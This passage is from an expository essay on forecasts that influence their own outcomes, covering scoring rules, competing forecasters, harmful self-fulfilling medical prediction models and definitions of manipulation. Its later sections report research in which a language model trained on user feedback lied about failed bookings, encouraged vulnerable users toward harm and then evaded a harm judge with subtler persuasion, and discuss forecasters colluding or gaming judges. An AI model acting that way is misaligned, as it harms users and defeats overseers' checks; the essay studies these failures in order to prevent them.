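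If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, the penalty stops the forecaster from gaining by steering the decision maker to a worse action, but doesn't make the forecaster lose by it. In Othman and Sandholm's example, honest forecasts incur no penalty on average, but neither does the false pair of 20% and 25%, since the forecast for action 2 is accurate.

Random choice also helps with retraining. In the authority example, a single forecast never settled, however often it was retrained. If the authority takes each action some of the time, whatever the forecast, one round of retraining on enough data gives the right conditional forecasts, and later rounds leave them unchanged. Boeken and colleagues prove this for any case in which the forecast affects the outcome only through the action.

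### Paying for good results

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) showed that a decision maker can get the best action without randomising by paying the forecaster in proportion to how good the outcome is. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the forecaster in Othman and Sandholm's example expects 0.5 from action 1 and 0.25 from action 2, so it wants the decision maker to take action 1.

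This payment rewards good advice but doesn't require accurate probabilities. The forecaster earns the same by reporting 50% and 25% as by reporting 99% and 3%, because both reports lead to action 1. A patient might agree to an operation on either forecast, but would prepare for it very differently.

Boeken and colleagues add a small reward for accuracy. Let U be the value of the result and s a strictly proper score for the action taken, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The forecaster earns

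U + Δ × s,

where Δ is smaller than the difference in expected value between any two actions. Even the largest possible gain in accuracy then can't make up for a worse action. With Δ = 0.2 and a rescaled quadratic score, honesty in Othman and Sandholm's example earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average. Steering the decision maker to action 2 earns about 0.41.

The evaluator has to observe how good the result was and know in advance that no two actions are nearly equal in value. Boeken and colleagues suggest this may be reasonable for a high-stakes yes-or-no choice, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. The guarantee doesn't cover close decisions, which are often the ones people seek advice about.

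The larger problem is stating the value of every result. Hudson points out that this is often difficult, and that the method may fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or their ability to report it. A powerful forecaster rewarded according to its users' reported satisfaction might gain by recommending an action that leaves them easy to please.

### Scoring each forecaster against the others

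Hudson's own solution needs neither random choice nor a statement of values. Two or more forecasters give conditional forecasts for every action, and the decision maker takes one of the actions. Each forecaster's reward is then

own score − average score of the other forecasters,

where all the scores come from an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper rule applied to the forecasts for that action.

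The formula from the first section shows why this helps. A forecaster's expected score is G(q), which depends only on how predictable the outcome is, minus a penalty for inaccuracy. Every forecaster's score contains the same G(q), so subtracting one score from another removes it. With two forecasters and the quadratic rule, the first one's expected reward is

2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the action taken and q is its true probability of success. The first forecaster gains by being more accurate than the second, but no longer gains from a predictable outcome.

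Chan's salary achieves the same result by adding an audit, and the repeated-outcome penalty does so by adding more outcomes. Hudson adds a second forecast of the same event, which works even if the event happens only once.

Two forecasters could still tell the same lie and both earn zero, even with the gain from predictability removed. Hudson therefore has the decision maker judge each action by its most favourable forecast and take the action that looks best. The table shows how this works in Othman and Sandholm's example with the logarithmic rule. Each pair of percentages gives the reported chances of success for actions 1 and 2.

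| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Action taken | First's reward | Second's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25% (honest) | 50%, 25% (honest) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20%, 25% | 20%, 25% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 25% (honest) | 20%, 25% | 1 | +0.223 | −0.223 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 60% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 50%, 25% (honest) | 50%, 60% | 2 | +0.253 | −0.253 |

If both forecasters give too low a forecast for action 1, either can gain 0.223 by reporting the honest 50%. That becomes the most favourable forecast for action 1, so the decision maker takes that action and the other forecaster's error counts in the scoring. If both give too high a forecast for action 2, either can gain 0.253 by reporting the honest 25%. The decision maker still takes action 2, because the other forecaster still gives it 60%. If both are honest, neither can gain by changing their report.

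Hudson's general proof follows the same steps. A forecaster who is honest about every action is at least as accurate as the others whichever action the decision maker takes, so their expected reward is at least zero. The rewards add up to zero, so in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own report, everyone's expected reward is exactly zero. If the forecasters' lies led to a worse action, at least one of them could expect more than zero by telling the truth, so this can't be an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the decision maker therefore takes the best action, and all the forecasts for it are honest.

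Hudson also proved that no other kind of symmetric rule can do this for every set of preferences a decision maker might have. The reward must be the forecaster's own score minus the average of the other forecasters' scores, though it can also include a term that depends only on the others' reports. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. For example, a company that pays several forecasters for their individual accuracy does not create them.

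### Which forecasts to act on

Decision makers may find it hard to keep judging each action by its most favourable forecast. If one adviser says an operation has a 90% chance of success and another says 30%, few patients would ignore the lower figure. With exactly two forecasters, the decision maker can instead take the action with the best average forecast. Hudson's theorem still holds if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, as they do for anyone who maximises expected utility.

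Averaging the forecasts can fail when there are three forecasters. Suppose action 1 succeeds 90% of the time and action 2 60%, but all three forecasters report 0% for action 1 and 60% for action 2. If one forecaster switches to 100% for action 1 and 0% for action 2, the averages are 33% and 40%, so the decision maker still takes action 2. The bad result persists because no forecaster can gain by switching alone. Two of them could change it together by reporting the truth about action 1 and 0% for action 2. Hudson (2024), in an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, proved that averaging works for any number of forecasters if they can form groups like this. Another solution is to pick one forecaster at random and follow that forecaster's advice.

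None of these methods strictly rewards honesty about actions that the decision maker doesn't take. Large lies carry some risk, because a rival can forecast good results for the neglected action until the decision maker takes it and the lie is scored, but smaller lies can go unpunished. This matters if the forecasts have another use, such as training an AI system on the predicted results of many actions when it can take only one.

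A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for every action could choose an action the forecasters disagree about whenever there is one, and otherwise choose the action with the best forecast. In theory, truthful reporting is then the only equilibrium. In practice, forecasters who are trying to be honest will sometimes differ by a percentage point, so the decision maker would be choosing actions because of noise.

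Randomising only among the actions that look good enough is more practical. Hudson shows that competition then produces honest forecasts for every action with some chance of being taken, and the decision maker can rule out the rest. Chen and colleagues' method would sometimes require a hospital to withhold life-saving care. With competing forecasters, the hospital could randomise between two good treatments and never withhold both.

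### Searching a long list of actions

Conditioning on an action removes the forecast's influence only if the description of the action specifies everything important. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about several restaurants without saying what they would order. The forecaster can still influence what the diner orders, perhaps by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal, which leads them to choose something cheap.

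Adding detail multiplies the number of actions. Twenty restaurants with fifty dishes each give 1,000 combinations. Hudson solves this by splitting the list in half and asking, for each half, what will happen if the final choice comes from it. The decision maker keeps the better half and repeats. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 actions, and twenty for about a million.

Early forecasts in this process affect which questions come later, but forecasters gain nothing by steering the search, because every later round also has an expected reward of zero in equilibrium. This requires the designer to leave out the optional extra term in the reward.

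The decision maker can also take a shortcut by first asking one forecaster which action the process will end up choosing, and then asking for competing forecasts of that action and of all the others together. If the prediction was right, a single comparison confirms it. This could save a great deal of time with a very capable forecaster, but it doesn't help the decision maker write the list of possible actions, which will leave out any useful action that nobody has thought of.

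### Training forecasters to compete

Hudson tested competition on small neural networks. The simulated world had eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. Another network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences usually chose actions with good forecasts, but sometimes chose others.

Hudson deliberately gave the forecaster an incentive to manipulate by training it to raise its logarithmic score, including any gain from changing the decision maker's choice. The first experiment compared three versions.

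| Training | Accuracy for the action taken | Accuracy across all actions | Value to the decision maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | Rose the most | Rose at first, then fell sharply | Levelled off early |
| Competition with an identical copy | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |
| Competition between two varied forecasts | Rose | Rose | Kept rising |

One network produced the varied forecasts, with a random part of it switched off each time. In both competitive versions, training adjusted each forecast while holding the rival forecast fixed.

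The forecaster with the ordinary score would have looked best to anyone who considered only the forecasts that could be checked against outcomes. Its errors also reinforced one another, because once its forecast for an action was inaccurate, training pushed the network to keep the decision maker away from that action and discouraged corrections that would have made it more attractive.

The second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition with an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient, which removed the credit for influencing the decision maker's choice. Competition between varied forecasts worked faster than the stop-gradient and ended with more accurate forecasts and better decisions, but its advantage over competition with an identical copy was not statistically significant.

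The match between the identical copy and the stop-gradient follows from the algebra. If two forecasts are the same, the difference between their scores is zero for every action, so changing the action can't raise the reward. The results for varied forecasts are more informative, because differences between the forecasts could have restored the incentive to steer.

Hudson gave two explanations for why varied forecasts performed better. The published paper suggests that when two forecasts differ, the more accurate one gains if the decision maker takes the action they describe, which helps training progress when it is stuck. The 2024 version suggested that the decision maker tried a wider range of actions. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

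The main results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic rule, averaged the forecasts, added more forecasters, first trained the network on historical data, or had the decision maker avoid the less promising half of the actions. But all the experiments used one kind of toy world, and the networks were far too simple to plan. The experiments show that competition can remove an incentive that the experimenter put there, but not how often ordinary training creates such an incentive, which a later section discusses.

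### When one forecaster knows more

Hudson's theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, steering can again increase a forecaster's reward. Suppose action 1 succeeds 50% of the time and action 2 25%, as before. The first forecaster knows this, but the second believes the figures are 40% and 45%.

If the first forecaster is honest, the most favourable forecasts for actions 1 and 2 are 50% and 45%, so the decision maker takes action 1. The first forecaster's expected reward under the quadratic rule is then 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. If the first forecaster instead reports 40% for action 1, the decision maker takes action 2, where the rival's error is larger, and the expected reward rises to 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. Competition has replaced the incentive to steer the decision maker towards predictable outcomes with an incentive to steer towards actions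 the rival has forecast badly.

The new incentive may be weaker in practice. To exploit it, a forecaster has to know where its rival is wrong, which is difficult if the two are about equally capable. Hudson regards forecasters having different information as a main open problem for the theory. It is also a serious limitation, since people often consult several experts because each knows something the others don't.

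Two copies of one AI system would share the same information, but each may reason, like the two newspapers' forecasters in the previous section, that the other will make the same report it does. It would then expect the two scores to cancel, so every report, honest or not, would have an expected reward of zero. The proof doesn't cover this case because it requires each forecaster to treat its rival's report as fixed.

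Collusion is a related risk. The forecasters' combined reward is always zero, so lying together neither raises nor lowers it. If both forecasters in Othman and Sandholm's example had some outside reason to prefer action 2, they could agree to forecast a worse result for action 1 than they expect. Their only incentive to break the agreement would be the 0.223 a forecaster could gain by doing so. That might be enough to make rival companies break it, but it might not be enough for two copies of a system with aims of its own.

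The rewards also cancel only the effects of forecasts. A forecaster able to act in other ways could predict an event its rival considers unlikely and then make it happen. Someone who forecasts a bank run while everyone else expects calm would profit by spreading a rumour that starts one. Hudson's proposal is meant for systems that can only make predictions.

### Thousands of decision makers

The theorem also assumes one decision maker who chooses from a list. A central bank or a hospital roughly fits, but the depositors in the bank example don't. There are thousands of them, and each decides partly by guessing what the others will do. Forecasts conditional on everything they might do would not help a newspaper reader much.

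Competition can still help a little in such cases. Suppose the newspaper publishes the first forecaster's single figure for the chance of a run. The second forecaster sees that figure and makes a forecast that stays hidden until the outcome is known. The second does best by reporting the true chance of a run given the published figure, so the first forecaster's expected reward is at most zero, and is zero only if the published figure is accurate. If the first forecaster announces that a run is certain, a run becomes 94.6% likely, and the forecaster now loses about 0.006 on average.

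This removes the incentive to exaggerate, so the depositors get an accurate forecast. But honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all have an expected reward of zero, so the forecaster has no reason to choose the one that saves the bank.

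## What counts as a manipulative forecast, and whether an evaluator can detect one

A forecaster who publishes the 10% figure because it saves the bank has chosen the forecast for its effect on the world. That is manipulation in the ordinary sense of the word, though few depositors would object to it. The six remedies don't settle whether such a forecast should count as manipulative, because they rest on different assumptions about what an honest forecaster would have said.

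### Four standards

The assumptions conflict most plainly when a forecast defeats itself, as in Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example. A forecast of many infections leads to a lockdown and so to few infections, while a forecast of few leads to no lockdown and so to many. The table below uses the probabilities from the earlier example, in which an authority steps in when the forecast is above 50%. A large outbreak has an 80% chance without a lockdown and a 25% chance with one, and the government acts only if a forecast prompts it to.

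| Standard | Report it calls for | Remedies that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| Match the probability had nothing been said | 80% | Audit penalties, hidden forecasts |
| Be accurate after publication | None exists | Exponential scoring rules, stop-gradients, the repeated-outcome penalty |
| Be accurate for each action | 80% without a lockdown, 25% with one | Conditional forecasts, competing forecasters |
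| Bring about the best outcome | Whatever leads to the better decision | Fines for bad outcomes, payment for good results |

Boeken and colleagues use the term "prophet's dilemma" for cases where no accurate forecast exists. (The biblical Jonah foretold the destruction of Nineveh, whose people repented and were spared.) They mention that one practical way to avoid the dilemma is to forecast infections only over periods too short for new public health measures to make much difference.

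A separate forecast for each action works well here, provided the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision. The best-outcome standard gives accuracy no weight. Suppose a large outbreak does 100 units of harm and a lockdown does L. A forecast above 50% leads to a lockdown and an expected harm of 25 + L, while any other forecast leads to an expected harm of 80. By this standard, the forecaster should give a forecast above 50% if L is below 55, and a forecast of 50% or lower if L is above 55. Forecasts of 51% and 99% are equally good because both lead to the same lockdown.

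The bank example has the opposite problem, because too many forecasts are accurate. Suppose this time that the bank is already in trouble and has a 70% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing 70% to match that probability raises the chance to about 72%, so the bank probably fails. Forecasts of 10%, 60% or 90% would each be accurate once published. A forecaster that wants as few bank runs as possible would print about 1%, which is false but lowers the chance to 8.1%.

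The 10% forecast is the hard case because it is accurate and saves the bank, but it also lowers the probability of a run by 60 points. An evaluator who compares it with publishing no forecast must therefore count it as a large intervention. Whether the newspaper has manipulated its readers depends on which standard the evaluator uses.

### Harm that looks like accuracy

Choosing the wrong standard can lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours.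 But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who were benefiting from it.

Hospitals often check such a model by its discrimination, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. As an illustration, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Under the old policy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive six months. Under the new policy, 60% and 20% do. Discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71, although 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

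In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 on this measure without extreme treatment effects. A beneficial model can also lose discrimination, because directing preventive treatment to high-risk patients brings their risk closer to everyone else's. The simulations covered four settings, which differed in whether the predicted outcome was good or bad and in whether doctors had previously treated everyone or nobody. Better discrimination meant harm in two settings and benefit in the other two.

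Calibration is more informative at first. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance, 40% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no treatment that affects outcomes. In the example, the hospital would notice that patients with a predicted 40% chance now survive only 20% of the time. This shows that outcomes have changed, but a beneficial model would also become miscalibrated. The miscalibration also disappears once the hospital retrains the model. The new version predicts 20%, doctors continue to withhold radiotherapy, and 20% survive, so the forecast is perfectly accurate after publication.

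A forecast for each treatment would have avoided the mistake. It would show 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow-growing ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind. But once nobody with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy, nobody can check the 40%. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish forecasts that are right for every action people take, which they call observationally correct, from forecasts that are right for every action, including those nobody takes. An observationally correct forecast can still lead to a harmful decision.

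Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps patients by giving it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then comparing how their patients fare. Such a trial measures the effect of the forecasts directly, and the second group provides the baseline, so nobody has to imagine it. They note that guidance from American and European medical regulators focuses instead on monitoring predictive performance, which would have looked excellent in this example.

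### Choosing a forecast by its consequences

Judging a forecaster by results alone could avoid rewarding accurate forecasts that kill people, but it would also encourage the forecaster to choose reports by their consequences. A forecaster that does this is an agent pursuing a goal through its readers, and it needs the right goal. In the lockdown example, a forecaster that rates the harm of a lockdown at 50 and one that rates it at 60 would publish opposite forecasts from the same evidence.

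Manipulative forecasts also deprive readers of information. If a government knows that the forecaster chooses reports for their effect, it learns from a figure above 50% only that the forecaster favours a lockdown, and nothing definite about infections. If the government then makes up its own mind, the forecaster loses influence as well as credibility.

Some people nevertheless accept this standard, for good reasons. Many forecasts are made to change what happens. A hospital that predicts readmissions hopes to prevent them, and so hopes its predictions turn out wrong. And when several forecasts are accurate, one still has to be chosen somehow. Under retraining, the bank's fate depended on whether the first forecast happened to be 59% or 61%, and it is hard to see why such an accident is better than a deliberate choice.

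Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar debate using Khosrowi's distinction between "appraisal" and "mitigation". Those who favour appraisal treat the influence of predictions as potentially good, while those who favour mitigation try to model people's reactions and cancel them out. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because letting values shape a model can destroy its credibility and cancelling its influence can lose benefits.

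Judging forecasts by their results is much easier to justify when everyone agrees on which result matters and someone can measure it, as with patients' survival. When the decision maker can be identified in advance, forecasts for each action seem preferable, because they leave the value judgements to the person who has to answer for the decision. Neither argument helps much with a newspaper's election forecast.

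### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

All four standards concern the report and its consequences, but the word "manipulation" usually also implies something about how the influence came about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed definitions from philosophy, law and computer science and found that they draw on four criteria.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. The causal diagrams discussed earlier can help reveal this incentive. The incentive alone doesn't make a system manipulative, because it may never learn the behaviour that would raise its reward. A language model may also manipulate people without this incentive, simply by imitating manipulative text.

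Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident. They discuss a test by Kenton and colleagues, in which an evaluator changes how actions affect the world and checks whether the system adapts. Suppose a simulated public reacted to forecasts in reverse, so that publishing a probability of p had the effect that publishing 1 − p has now. A forecaster that was trying to make the bank fail would switch to announcing that there was no danger.

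A forecaster optimising only for a high quadratic score would pass this test. In the reversed world its best report is about 49%, which is almost exactly accurate, because alarming people no longer makes a run easier to predict. To expose it, the experimenter has to alter the influence function so that reassurance scores slightly better than alarm, then see whether the forecaster switches to reassurance. Such tests can work, but the experimenter must already suspect what the forecaster is optimising for and needs a convincing simulation of its readers.

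Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people what they are aware of is an unreliable way to measure it, since they may misunderstand the system or agree with whatever the questioner seems to suggest. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful proxy that sometimes backfires. It can mislead in the case of forecasts, because the influence looks open when every reader sees the published number, even though nobody can see why the forecaster chose it.

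One definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Applying this definition again requires someone to work out what would have happened otherwise, and also to judge what is good for people. Some researchers avoid having to judge harm by classifying all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so as to change what students understand, and that the program would be useless if it stopped trying to change their understanding.

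In the forecasts from earlier sections, harm doesn't always occur together with the other three criteria. The table measures harm relative to a baseline in which nobody publishes a forecast and the bank has a 10% chance of a run.

| Forecast | Incentive | Intent | Covert | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score-maximiser announces a certain run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A score-maximiser reports 3% because reassurance pays best | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
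| A retrained forecaster settles on an accurate 90% | No | No | No | Yes |
| An honest flood warning empties a town | No | No | No | No |

A penalty that requires all four criteria would miss the retrained forecaster, which may well destroy the bank. A penalty that requires only harm would miss the second forecaster, which says whatever is rewarded and will do damage as soon as alarm is rewarded more. Any measure based on influence alone would penalise the flood warning. The criteria help a designer decide what kind of failure they are worried about, but they don't combine into a single quantity to subtract from a reward.

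### Penalising changes in what people want

A designer might have more success targeting one well-defined kind of influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach to systems that choose what people read or watch. A recommender rewarded for long-term engagement can increase its reward by making its users' tastes easier to satisfy, much as a forecaster can by making events easier to predict.

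They simulated users whose tastes drift in response to what they see. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting people toward those tastes. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated ten-step histories to predict what users would choose next and to infer how their tastes were changing. The designer could then simulate how tastes would develop under a new recommender before releasing it.

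The penalty compares these changes with "safe shifts", changes that the designer is willing to trust. In one version, tastes stay as they were. The other uses the tastes people would have developed under random recommendations, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised system's reward gives equal weight to how engaging its recommendations are under users' current tastes and under each of the two safe alternatives.

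| Recommender | Engagement under current tastes | Under starting tastes | Under tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system changed its users so much that their former selves would have found its recommendations worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced current engagement by about 30%.

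These figures rely on the simulated users' true tastes, which a real company could never observe. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with the learned model of users. The model still ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones, so it would have supported the right decision, but its errors favoured the manipulative systems. On the total of the three measures, it gave the unpenalised long-term system 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. When that system had also trained inside the learned model, the estimate was 7.17 and the true figure 3.36. The model slightly underrated the penalised systems. These errors are what one would expect if the trained system benefits from the evaluator's mistakes, though a single simulation can't establish a general pattern.

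Applying the same penalty to forecasts would have one advantage over a general penalty on influence. It would not penalise the flood warning, which changes residents' beliefs but not what they want. However, it would also miss the false announcement that causes a bank run. Depositors want to keep their savings both before and after the announcement, which only changes their beliefs about whether the savings are safe. A penalty on preference shifts might stop a forecaster from slowly making its audience more predictable over many years, but it would miss a single ruinous forecast like this one. Extending the penalty to beliefs would penalise every forecast that tells people something new.

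### Measuring manipulation by language models

Researchers who study chatbots have recently begun to measure manipulation in people rather than in simulations. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. They say that manipulation, unlike rational persuasion, bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. It can do harm as a process, because it fails to respect that ability, and through its outcome, if the person ends up acting against their own interests.

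Participants rated their view on a question about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100, then either discussed the question with the model or read a set of information cards. Afterwards they rated their view again and decided whether to act on it by making a commitment or spending money. In one condition, the model was told to use particular manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal. In another, it had the hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what the conversation adds to selective information.

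The model manipulated people when told to, and it changed both their beliefs and their behaviour. But how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed them. An evaluator who reads transcripts may therefore reach a different verdict on the same system from one who measures changes in participants. Results also differed between subjects and between countries, so a test in one setting may be a poor guide to another.

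Both methods have problems when applied to forecasts. A published "90%" contains no flattery, false urgency or emotional appeal, so there are no manipulative techniques to count. An evaluator can measure how much a forecast changes readers' beliefs, as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does for chatbots that steer users towards hidden objectives. But a good forecast of a surprising event should also change beliefs a lot, so this measure can separate manipulation from information only if someone already knows what readers ought to believe.

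Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model as the judge. They usually report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had a model label acts of deception in records of a game played by AI agents. Agreement between the model and human raters was 0.71, compared with 0.79 between two humans. This is a respectable result for a task that involved inferring a player's intentions.

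*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found that a judge was much weaker on fine distinctions than on coarse ones. The judge classified chatbots' replies to users who had disagreed with them, including what happened to the chatbot's original claim. On that question, its agreement with a human was 0.52, about the same as the 0.54 between two humans. But when both humans chose the same one of four categories, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. It matched them 85.2% of the time when the question was simply whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim.

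Human agreement is a limited measure. Two people can agree that a forecast looks honest and both be wrong, because what makes it manipulative may be a fact about depositors that neither knows. These studies also tested judges on replies from systems that had not been trained to satisfy them, whereas a penalty in the reward trains the system to satisfy its judge.

### Training against a judge

Suppose a judge estimates how manipulative a report is and the designer subtracts λ times the estimate. If m is the true amount of manipulation and e is the judge's error, the forecaster receives

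score − λ(m + e).

The forecaster can raise this reward by manipulating less, or by finding reports for which e is negative, meaning that the judge underrates the manipulation. A larger λ strengthens both incentives equally. The forecaster doesn't have to understand the judge or intend to deceive it, because training reinforces whatever reports receive more reward, including those whose manipulation the judge underrates.

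A low average error is therefore weak protection. Suppose the judge overlooks 5% of manipulative reports, and the forecaster can accompany its announcement of a certain run with any of 100 explanations. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one explanation gets past the judge is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%.

With 20 explanations, the chance that the judge misses at least one is still 64%. The judge's misses probably cluster in practice, which would lower these figures, but a forecaster that found one explanation the judge misses could then use many similar ones. If the judge misses the manipulation, the penalty doesn't apply, however heavy it is, and the announcement scores its full 0.892, compared with 0.820 for the honest 10% forecast.

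The designer can forbid explanations and allow only a number. This leaves the forecaster far fewer ways to mislead the judge, but it also gives the judge far less evidence. For a bank that is certain to fail, "100%" is the right answer. To tell an honest "100%" from a manipulative one, the judge needs its own estimate of the chance of a run, which makes it an auditor. In the earlier calculation, a heavily penalised forecaster repeated a biased auditor's mistake.

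The best evidence on what happens in practice comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to earn approval from simulated users. They didn't tell it to manipulate anyone. In each round the model talked to users, received a thumbs up or down, then trained on those ratings. At first it behaved almost entirely well, but within a few rounds it had learned to do serious harm.

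The model learned different behaviours depending on what users could see and what they wanted to hear. In conversations about personal problems, it encouraged users who were tempted by drugs or violence, because they rewarded encouragement. When a booking system failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model claimed the booking had gone through. It also learned to leave out the dangers of harmful choices when users who made those choices were likely to give better ratings afterwards.

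Most real users wouldn't reward such behaviour, so Williams and colleagues repeated the conversations about personal problems with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and to harm only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when nothing in the backgrounds described the vulnerable users as gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

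Averages could hide a manipulative forecaster in the same way. If it were perfectly accurate on 98% of questions and announced certainty only on the other 2%, about banks near a tipping point, and the true chance for those banks became 94.6%, its average error would be about a tenth of a percentage point.

Williams and colleagues then added a judge, a different language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions: one with a general description of harm, one with a list of principles, one with a five-point scale, and one in which the trained model also learned to avoid whatever the judge rejected. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was reliably best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather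 at their destination. This was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful, as it would be for most people.

In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the judge caught the obvious cases, which removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. Adding ordinary safety training had a worse effect, because it improved the model's results on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the data.

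The model's written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the manipulation. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while openly planning to deceive them. An evaluator looking for intent there would find sincere-sounding concern. Williams and colleagues conclude that training can distort a model's reasoning towards whatever earned reward, so its stated reasons are poor evidence of why it acted.

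The experiments used only simulated users, and both the trained model and the judge were small by current standards. A modern judge would surely catch the weather trick, but a modern chatbot would also have better tricks, and the experiments don't show whether the judge or the chatbot gains more as both improve.

Screening can work when the evaluator has a sound starting point. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) have an agent screen each new experience before learning from it. The agent simulates some training with and without the experience, scores both results using its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, these agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true objective, while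 ordinary agents learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

The guarantee depends on the evaluator's accuracy. If its estimates are within ε of the truth, it is certain to reject experiences that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, but it may accept anything less harmful. In the bank example, announcing that a run is certain lowers forecast accuracy by only about 0.006. An evaluator that measured only forecast accuracy would need an error below 0.003 to be sure of rejecting that announcement. One that also valued the bank's survival could be much less precise, but someone would have had to include that survival in its measure of performance.

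The method also needs initial data free of the behaviour it is meant to prevent. For a forecaster, forecasts that nobody read would be a natural source. The evaluator could learn from them what accurate forecasting looks like, but not how readers react.

### An experiment that could decide it

An experiment could test whether a learned judge can supply the penalty. The experimenters would need many similar cases, such as patients or small towns, and would randomly choose where to publish forecasts and where to withhold them. Comparing outcomes between the two sets of cases would measure the forecasts' effect without relying on anyone's opinion, as in the trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend. The experimenters would train one group of forecasters with the judge's penalty and a second without it. They would score a third group only on withheld forecasts, which gives no reward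 for influence.

The experimenters should track both the judge's penalty and the excess influence over the third group as training continues. If both fall and stay low, including on kinds of cases that are new to the judge, then detection works well enough to build on. If the penalty falls while the excess influence remains, the forecasters have learned to avoid the penalty without giving up that influence. Williams and colleagues' booking task looks like an example of the second result, but none of the studies above made this comparison with forecasters. The experimenters should also count how many honest warnings the judge penalises, since a judge that penalises every influential forecast would appear to succeed.

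They would still have to tell the judge which of the four standards to apply, and they can't settle that by measurement. One option, which Carroll and colleagues suggest in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, is to ask users beforehand how they would like a system to influence them, and afterwards whether they approve of the change. Depositors might well say in advance that, of two accurate forecasts, they want the one that keeps their bank open. Approval given afterwards is less reliable, because a system that can change what people want can also change what they approve of.

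## Whether trained forecasters exploit their influence

A penalty for manipulation is worth having only if forecasters would otherwise manipulate. The forecaster in the bank example announces that a run is certain because it predicts how readers will react and picks the report with the best expected score. But a real forecaster does whatever its training taught it. If ordinary training never teaches it to steer outcomes, a penalty has nothing to prevent and may still distort honest forecasts, as it did with the flood warning.

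### Answers that are already fixed

During training, a language model reads part of a document and predicts the next word, and the training software then adjusts the model to make the actual next word more likely. That word is already in the document, so the prediction can't change it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls this postdiction in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* and argues that it gives a model no training incentive to manipulate the world.

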